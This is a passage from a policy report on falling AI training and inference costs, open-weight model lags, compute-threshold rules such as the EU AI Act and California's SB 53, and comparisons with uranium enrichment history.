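The 8-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model to them. They counted improvement that larger models and more data could not explain as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval alone, the cost in the example ranges from about $40,000 to $3 million.

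A simpler method is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, publishes figures for training compute and an index that combines many tests into one score. The method is unreliable because different pairs of models give very different results. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 came out nine months after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored higher and used about an eighth of the training compute. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, matched xAI's Grok 4 after less than seven months with 1/86 of the compute. Extrapolated to a full year, the first pair implies a 15-fold improvement and the second more than 3,000-fold. Companies also rarely disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative.

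MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits lines through many such levels and estimates the rate in its title, a halving about every two months. At that pace, the $100 million run would cost less than $10 after four years. If the rate is real, it probably describes a short period of catching up rather than a trend that can last.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence two years later in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess had risen to 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2 and 50. He also accepted a serious criticism from the economist Parker Whitfill, who had argued that the 2024 study could have made progress look much faster or slower than it was because it assumed that all developers were equally good at any given date.

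### Improvements that need a large computer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the improvements experimentally instead of inferring them from published scores. They trained small models with and without techniques introduced since 2012 and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most techniques saved less than half the compute. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains, because the improvements partly overlap. Even with other studies' estimates for techniques they had not tested, the total gain was under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' rate over the same period.

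Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain came from two changes that help large models more than small ones. The more important was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design that current language models use. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that compute. Extrapolating to the typical size of notable models in 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. The second change, known as Chinchilla scaling, was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year.

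The total is an extrapolation. The LSTMs in the experiments used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the 2023 models whose efficiency the experiments are meant to explain, so a modest error in the trend would become large when extended to those models. But the experiments themselves show that the Transformer's advantage grows with size.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers estimated the historical rate by measuring progress against an old design, and mistook the growing benefit of one invention for a steady supply of new ones. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger modern models becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series is twice as efficient throughout, so it shows no yearly improvement. A developer who spends $100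 million in 2026 already uses Transformers and knows how to balance model size against training data, so the cost will keep falling at the historical rate only if somebody finds new improvements of similar size.

Experiments with small models since then point to slower progress. In one public contest, programmers race to train a small model to the standard of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, on a fixed set of eight chips. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 between May 2024 and March 2026. Ideas they invented account for a factor of only 1.6 in this 31-fold gain. Most of the rest came from importing or adapting published techniques that the starting code lacked. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets an improvement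 of 1.6 times a year, or about 2.2 if better data is included.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At the largest size they tried, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Using the newest of both reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the product of the two separate reductions. The relative contributions of data and recipes could differ at the frontier, since Patel and Han expect careful filtering to help small models most, and some of the recipes exist mainly to make very large training runs possible.

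The table applies these rates to the $100 million run, with the same 30-month halving for chips.

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Small models (Gundlach; Patel and Han) | 1.6 times | $5.0 million |
| Extrapolation to large models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 times | $1.7 million |
| Published results, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 times | $0.5 million |
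| Best guess in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 10 times | $3,300 |

The last row includes improvements to the later stages of training, which the other three mostly leave out. Those improvements have mattered a lot recently, so the slower rates are probably too low for models of the past two years. But nobody has measured the rate of 10 times a year well, and four years is a long time to sustain it. A cost between $0.5 million and $5 million seems a safer estimate for a developer who trains from scratch with public methods.

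### What small developers gain

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped companies with large budgets more than those with small ones. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, they estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain. Better chips would have brought a gain of about 32-fold over the same time.

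A small company trying to match an old frontier model can still benefit from improvements that work best at large scale, because they save the most when the target is demanding. But the cost can fall a long way and still be too high for the company. Small developers are also less likely to discover the next such improvement, because it may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in the small experiments they can afford.

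Newcomers may not know the best existing methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry made models 7.5 times as efficient over the period it covers, but that developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed for the same capability. Part of that difference comes from proprietary methods, so a newcomer who relies on public knowledge could need many times more compute than the leading company for the same result. Compute was much more important at the frontier, where it grew nearly 5,000-fold, while technical improvements had their largest effects on models below the frontier.

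AI systems now do some of the research that makes AI cheaper, so the rate at which costs fall could change. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled whether this could produce progress that keeps accelerating without more chips or researchers, and it did in 49% of his simulations. His largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency improvement, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a possible limit. If new algorithms help only at large scale, even a sudden, large improvement in them would have little effect until someone has enough compute to use them. Small developers would then have to wait for cheaper chips before they could benefit.

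### Prices for fixed targets

Actual prices avoid some of these problems because they include everything that makes a result cheaper. The best-documented training example is again GPT-2, this time the largest version. OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 Google processors that rented for $8 an hour each, for a total of about $43,000. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes beating GPT-2's average score on 22 tests in about three hours with eight newer chips, for $73. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year (summary quoted in Willison, 2026). By March 14, 2026, the fastest run took 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarizes software projects. That run would cost about $40 at the rental price Karpathy paid.

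Gundlach estimates that chips delivered roughly ten times as much computation per dollar in 2024 as in 2019. At that rate, the price of computation halves every 18 months, rather than every 30 months as assumed earlier. Karpathy's $73 run used the same type of chip, so software and data account for the remaining fall in cost, a factor of about 60, or 1.8 per year. That rate agrees well with the experiments on small models.

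The cost of using a model has fallen faster. ARC-AGI-1, a long-running test, consists of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but the puzzles were hard for AI until late 2024. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* lists the cost per puzzle next to each score because the organizers consider efficiency part of intelligence. The table's ARC figures come from AIgazine and The Decoder.

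| Fixed target | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model to GPT-2's level | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (January 2026) | 590-fold |
| Solve one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, with 73 to 76% accuracy | $200 (o3-preview, December 2024) | $0.67 (GPT-5.1, November 2025) | 300-fold |
| Solve one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, with about 21% accuracy | $11 (o1-pro) | $0.05 (o4-mini) | 220-fold |

The 300-fold fall in 11 months overstates the general trend. GPT-5.1 scored three points lower than o3-preview, an experimental version substantially different from the o3 that OpenAI later released. OpenAI had also tuned o3-preview on some of the test's public practice puzzles. The first system to reach a score is often inefficient, so the price drops steeply once anyone tries to reduce it.

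Across six other tests, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines were also the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, found that the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. After accounting for the part of that fall due to cheaper chips and competition between sellers, the paper attributes a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms.

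Buyers who always want the best model benefit much less from these falling costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of processing a given amount of text fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, but prices for flagship models showed no steady decline. Their developers have put the savings into larger and more capable systems. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, even as the compute needed for any fixed result has fallen.

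### Distillation and longer thinking

A developer can also avoid much of the cost through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a stronger existing one. This is easier than training it to learn everything from raw text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train.

That 3% excludes the cost of the original model. Researchers normally count only the compute used for the small model, so distillation appears in their figures as a large gain in efficiency. This may partly explain the very high catch-up rates, though some studies that tried to exclude distilled models also found fast progress. Distillation can give many more developers access to a capability, but only after someone has paid the full price to develop it. A model's owner can try to prevent imitation by restricting access to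 the model's outputs, but this is hard while selling them to millions of customers.

A user can also get better results from a trained model by giving it more computation for each question. Reasoning models use this extra computation to work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first of these models improved results as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, but with much higher running costs. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the contest's budget and 87.5% with far more computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

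This saves money for someone who needs only a few answers, because they can pay a high price per answer and avoid an expensive training run, but a company with millions of users soon spends more on running the model than it saved on training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that these costs can be significant but argues that they do not last, because the price of any fixed capability drops so quickly. The ARC prices support that argument.

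### Downloading a model instead of training one

The largest saving comes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model without paying to train it. They can also modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The cost of obtaining a capability therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model has it.

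Researchers measure this lag as the time since closed models first reached the same level. The figures below are the latest for each measure.

| What researchers compared | Lag behind the best closed models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, overall index (Epoch AI) | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models, cyber skills (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Open-weight models, cyber skills (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
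| Models that run on one consumer graphics card (Epoch AI) | A year or less | August 2025 |

AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It had estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap has narrowed in its tests. Epoch AI's overall figure in October 2025 was slightly shorter, at about three months. Small changes like these may just reflect the timing of model releases.

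The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or because its questions have leaked into their data, so the longer lag is probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar work. When the frontier is moving fast, even a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

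Most people could not run the best open-weight models at home. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi-K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, the weights would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, and a high-end gaming card has only a few dozen gigabytes. A user would have to rent a server, which costs far less than training a model but leaves a record with the company that owns the server.

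*Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on four measures. The lag may have changed since August 2025, but if it is about the same, models that run on a home computer in late 2026 match the best models of late 2025, at least on the tests. A government would then have about a year to prepare for a new capability before people could use it on their own computers, and perhaps six months before they could use it on a rented server. These users need no training compute, so legal thresholds based on it can apply only to the developer.

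### Does a test score measure danger?

None of the capabilities in the price table, such as writing at GPT-2's level or solving ARC puzzles, is dangerous. Their falling prices are evidence about dangerous capabilities only if those get cheaper in a similar way. The cyber results suggest that they do, but a little more slowly. Open-weight models take longer to catch up in hacking than on Epoch AI's overall index. AISI also found them further behind in long simulated network attacks, which are closer to real attacks, than in short technical tasks.

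Most harmful projects also involve steps that a written test leaves out. A model may answer biology questions as well as an expert and still be little help to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. Running many copies of a cheap model does not always make up for its weakness, because if it cannot do an essential step, every copy will fail at that step. Tadepalli makes this point about research, where any number of first-year students might fail to replace one outstanding scientist.

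But a score can also make a model look safer than it is. Testers run a model with particular tools, instructions and amounts of computation, and someone may later find a setup that makes it more capable. According to estimates that Ho collected, a single technique for improving the setup can help as much as training the model with 5 to 30 times more compute. So a published model can become more dangerous long after its developer tested it, even if its weights never change.

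Measuring the cost of the harmful task itself is more informative. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish fixes for security flaws before users receive the update. The researchers gave the model these fixes, and it turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Even this cost is a useful measure of danger only for a limited time, because the attacks stop working once users have the update. If Firefox delivered its fixes faster, the same model at the same price would do less harm.

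## AI rules that draw a fixed line in training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States decide which AI models need extra oversight partly by whether their training used more than a fixed number of operations. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, so officials know early which models to watch. But any danger comes from what the finished model can do, and better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model without exceeding that limit.

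### Where the lines are

| Rule | Line | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety plans, incident reports | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
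| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Proposal only |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | A ban | Proposal only |

*Article 51* of the EU's act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with less compute if it judges the model equally capable. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

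California's line is ten times higher. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), so a developer cannot stay under the line by splitting the training into stages. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the RAISE Act with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amendments replaced the original test, which was based on how much a developer spent on compute, with the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Better algorithms do not weaken a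 revenue test, but the test spares a small, efficient company the heaviest duties however capable its model is.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the strictest proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for postponing, possibly for decades, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. It would also ban keeping groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored buildings.

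The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. If each H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone cheating with one unmonitored group of chips would therefore make slow progress with present algorithms. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms.

No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has not become law either.

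### How much a fixed line lets through

Suppose algorithms become g times as efficient each year. After t years, a model trained with C operations performs as well as one that would take

C × g^t

operations today. The table applies this to Europe's 10^25 line, using three of the rates that researchers have proposed. Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3, close to the estimate from published models, while the experiments on small models suggest about 1.6 and Epoch AI's best guess is 10.

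| Yearly gain | What the line allows after 2 years, in today's FLOP | After 4 years | Where the line must be after 4 years to block the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 10^29 | 10^21 |

At the middle rate, a model trained a little over two years from now with compute just under the European line would match one trained today with compute just over California's line.

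Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was already about three years old by the end of 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, dates it to 2023, when GPT-4 had just become the first model known to exceed that amount. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer in late 2026 could stay under the threshold and match a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. At the slowest rate, the gain over those three years is still fourfold.

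More models also cross the line every year, because developers keep spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. Regulators could end up supervising many models that are no longer remarkable while missing more capable ones that fall below the line.

People who agree that the threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it, depending on what they think the law is for. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That makes sense if the law is meant to cover whichever models are currently the most advanced, and Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the threshold in step with "the state of the art".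 But if a certain level of ability is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Raising it would exempt even more of the dangerous models that have become cheaper to train.

The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities in an internal note, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April, it had not committed to an update, although experts and several governments had asked for one.

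### A first filter

The best-known defense of compute thresholds is that they are only a first step. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat training compute as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits this purpose because it is easy to measure and more of it generally makes a model more capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also supports thresholds as a way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance, though it accepts many of the criticisms.

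Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks training compute is an unreliable filter for risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed lines "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Besides better algorithms, developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, to stay under the line, because the small model's own training may take far less compute than the line allows. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so counting it will rarely push a model over the line, even if the fine-tuning adds a dangerous skill. The lines also exclude any extra compute that users give a finished model to answer each question.

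*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers also counting the computation used to run a model, but the model's legal status would then depend on how somebody used it. The loophole also has limits. A model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more computation per question.

Heim and Koessler's defense answers part of Hooker's criticism. If crossing the line only leads to a test, the developer of a harmless model above it loses some time and money. The defense is weaker for dangerous models below the line, because they don't trigger the test. Europe can still designate such models individually, but officials must first find out about them. California's legislature acknowledged the gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation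 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Two effects of better efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why dangerous abilities might appear first in the most expensive models. If they do, a line that covers only those models could still be useful.

In their model, a developer spends i dollars. Hardware turns the money into b operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance p:

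b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to the amount of training data instead of money.

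Suppose a model can find and exploit serious software flaws once its performance reaches a certain level. The company with the largest budget reaches that level first. Later improvements let a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual, reach it too, but by then the leader has a better model. A government that watches only the leader will therefore see each new ability before most people can use it. This gives the government what Pilz and colleagues call a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to people who would misuse it.

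If everyone had to train their own models, a rough calculation suggests that period could last about two to six years. Suppose the leader first reaches the ability with a $100 million training run, and the price of a computing operation halves every 30 months. A developer with $1 million would have to wait about six years if algorithmic efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, a little over three years if it improved threefold, and just under two if it improved tenfold. Even the shortest wait would give a government useful time to prepare.

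### Does control of the frontier buy that time?

The largest developers usually discover new general abilities first, but a narrow model can be dangerous without much compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took only about 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of Europe's line and a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's treaty would begin monitoring. AlphaFold has been very useful to biologists, but similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. Controls on frontier models give little warning of such a tool.

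A company that has trained a model may also not discover what it can do until customers have it, and by then part of the critical period has passed. This is the main reason to require tests before release, and the calculation of two to six years assumes that these tests work.

Smaller developers can also download a model that has the ability, which the calculation assumes they cannot do. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones after roughly four to ten months, depending on the test, so most of the delay disappears once somebody publishes the weights. Theft of a closed model's weights could end the delay sooner. The calculation therefore estimates how long the delay could last if the weights stayed secret, and the time governments actually have is closer to the open-weight lag.

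Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that every developer gets new algorithms at the same time and keeps its budget constant. Neither is true, but the errors mostly favor the leaders. They keep their best methods private and have raised their spending faster than anyone else, which lengthens their lead. (It does nothing to slow a developer who has the weights.)

The leader's better models may help with defense less than its lead suggests. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. Near that ceiling, the leader's models may no longer be much better than an attacker's, although the leader can still run more copies. On other tasks, attack may be easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent protein model may not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design.

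Despite these objections, frontier control is likely to give governments several months' warning of general abilities such as hacking, and possibly years if the leading companies keep both weights and methods secret. The warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and frontier control gives far less protection against specialized models.

### Lowering the line

Regulators could keep blocking a fixed ability by lowering the line every year. They would first have to decide how fast algorithms improve, and after four years the estimates in the table give lines that differ by a factor of about 1,500. Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the algorithms. A line defined in effective compute would include this adjustment, but somebody would still have to measure each developer's efficiency.

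The main drawback is that monitoring would intrude on more and more people. Scher and colleagues calculate that if AI training becomes three times as efficient each year, the smallest group of chips that inspectors track would have to shrink by two-thirds each year to give the same assurance. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

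The researchers' alternative is to stop the algorithms from improving. The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general AI more capable, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. The researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers might reveal violations. They also worry about sudden jumps, because a single invention like the Transformer, which they credit with a 7.2-fold reduction in compute, would bring nearly two years of expected progress at once.

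The logic is sound, because a compute cap cannot stay effective for decades if algorithms keep improving. But the drawbacks are much greater than those of an ordinary reporting law. Governments would have to police ideas as well as machines, and useful research would stop along with the dangerous kind. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could misuse the powers, although they argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is small will find these drawbacks hard to accept.

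### Testing what models can do

Testing a model directly avoids having to guess its ability from compute. It could also catch an efficient model from a small company, if that company has to take the test. Legislators have begun to move toward this approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would make AI companies responsible for taking reasonable care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove the compute thresholds in California and New York. A separate House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would override state laws for three years.

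The main drawback of testing is that it comes late and can miss capabilities. By the time a model is ready to test, the developer has already trained it, and it can be stolen. A better setup may later make it more capable than the test showed. Officials also need skilled testers and access to the most advanced models, and they could not examine every small model. A compute line is probably the cheapest way to choose which models to test, as long as officials can also order tests of models below it.

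### Limiting publication

Releasing a model's weights shortens the critical period more than anything else a developer does voluntarily. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving only responsible researchers controlled access to powerful models, instead of letting anyone download them. Companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

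Restricting the release of weights is more promising than restricting the publication of methods, because a downloaded model works immediately, while someone who reads a published method must still pay for training. The 1960 agreement to keep centrifuge research secret probably delayed each new program by a few years, and secrecy about AI methods might cause similar delays. But restrictions mainly hurt people who mean no harm. Outside researchers lose the chance to examine the models, small companies lose a cheap alternative to the leaders, and a few firms gain even more control. A restriction in one country would also achieve little while developers elsewhere, especially in China, keep publishing competitive models.

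### Using the delay

Governments can also accept that a capability will spread and prepare for it. To prepare for hacking, the leading companies could use their strongest models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. For this to work, companies would have to tell officials early what their models can do, and users would have to install the repairs.

The main drawback is that society has to pay for defenses before the harm is visible, possibly against threats that never arrive. Some defenses also bring risks. Pilz and colleagues note that automated cyber defenses may need access to sensitive networks, and that protecting people from manipulation could mean monitoring their private messages. Scher and colleagues do not think defense can be enough, because at least one new technology is likely to be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Even where defense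 eventually wins, they expect a dangerous period first, because AI may learn to attack critical systems before anyone has finished repairing them.

That is a good argument against relying on defense alone, but not a strong one for delaying it. For biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier who refuses a dangerous order stops the buyer whether the model that advised the buyer was trained with 10^26 operations or 10^20.

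## What the cases share and where enrichment and AI differ

The nuclear cases run from 1943 to 2026, and some of their figures are much more reliable than others. In the table, M marks a measurement or a figure from records, E an estimate, and C a claim or plan by the developer.

| Case | Money | People | Floor area | Electricity per SWU | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge's diffusion plant | $8.2 billion in 2012 dollars (M) | 12,000 (M) | 178,000 m² (M) | 2,500 kWh (M, later plants) | 27 months to first product (M) |
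| Kemp's centrifuge plant for one bomb a year | $20 million (E) | A few dozen (E) | 190 m² or more (E) | 50 to 250 kWh (E) | 2 years for a design (E) |
| Iraq, 1981–1991 | Over $1 billion (E) | 27,000 in the whole nuclear effort (E) | No figure | No figure | No bomb's worth in 9 years (M) |
| Iran, 1987–2025 | No figure | Thousands over several decades (E) | No figure | No figure | 19 years to a working cascade (M) |
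| Livermore's lasers, to 1999 | $1.9 billion (M) | 500 at the end (M) | No figure | 125 kWh (C) | No commercial plant in 26 years (M) |
| Paducah | $1.76 billion (C) | No figure | 75% less than centrifuges (C) | Under 10 kWh (E, Snyder's model) | Production in 2030 (C) |

Almost everything known about K-25 comes from government records, while the only independent figure for Paducah comes from Snyder's model of a process the plant may not use.

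The plants also differ greatly in size. K-25's planners first aimed for nearly 15 significant quantities a year, and Kemp's plant would make one. Paducah could do the separative work for about 1,100, although its license forbids enrichment above 8%. K-25 cost roughly $100,000 per SWU of yearly capacity, while Kemp's plant would cost $3,700 and Paducah $293. Much of the cost difference between Kemp's plant and Paducah probably comes from size, since a fuel plant like Paducah spreads its fixed costs over a thousand times as much work.

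In every case, making a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU), so engineers could only make each SWU cheaper. During the war, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The centrifuge made the uranium route affordable for much poorer countries.

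The outward signs of enrichment shrank as its cost fell. But Iraq and Livermore each spent more than $1 billion without ending up with a production plant that worked properly, so the falling cost applies only to the programs that succeeded.

### What corresponds to uranium?

People who compare AI with nuclear technology disagree about which parts of the two correspond. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared compute to enriched uranium in an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares a chip to a centrifuge, a data center to an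 enrichment plant and a trained model to enriched uranium.

A chip is best compared to a centrifuge. Both process something else without being used up, and their owners can use them for harmless or harmful purposes. Selling chips is therefore more like selling enrichment machines than selling bombs. Governments have taken sales of enrichment machines seriously too. In 1954, for example, the United States blocked the sale of three centrifuges to Brazil.

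### Cheaper units and fewer units

The cost of enriching uranium or training a model depends on two things:

cost = units of work × price per unit

The number of separative work units (SWU) needed to enrich uranium follows from Dirac's formula once the operator has chosen the feed, product and tails, so centrifuges and lasers can change only the price of each SWU. AI computation is measured in arithmetic operations. Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation, much as centrifuges lowered the price of each SWU. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed, which no improvement in enrichment machines has done for SWU.

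In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner imagines a nuclear equivalent in which a small bomb needs less and less uranium, enriched to lower and lower levels. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

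Producing one significant quantity takes 6,110 kg of natural uranium. If that amount fell by a factor of three every year, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for algorithms, it would be about 75 kg after four years and about 100 grams after ten. Soil contains roughly 3 grams of uranium per tonne, so the soil from a hole five meters square and less than a meter and a half deep would contain 100 grams.

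A country needs fewer additional SWU if it starts with enriched uranium, as Iran could have done with its 60% stock. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a similar head start. But Iran had to do the first 98% of the work itself, while the person who downloads a model pays nothing for the original training. Each bomb would also use up part of Iran's stock, whereas downloading a model leaves it available to everyone else.

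### Which rules go out of date

Whether a rule stays useful depends on what it measures and on what has improved.

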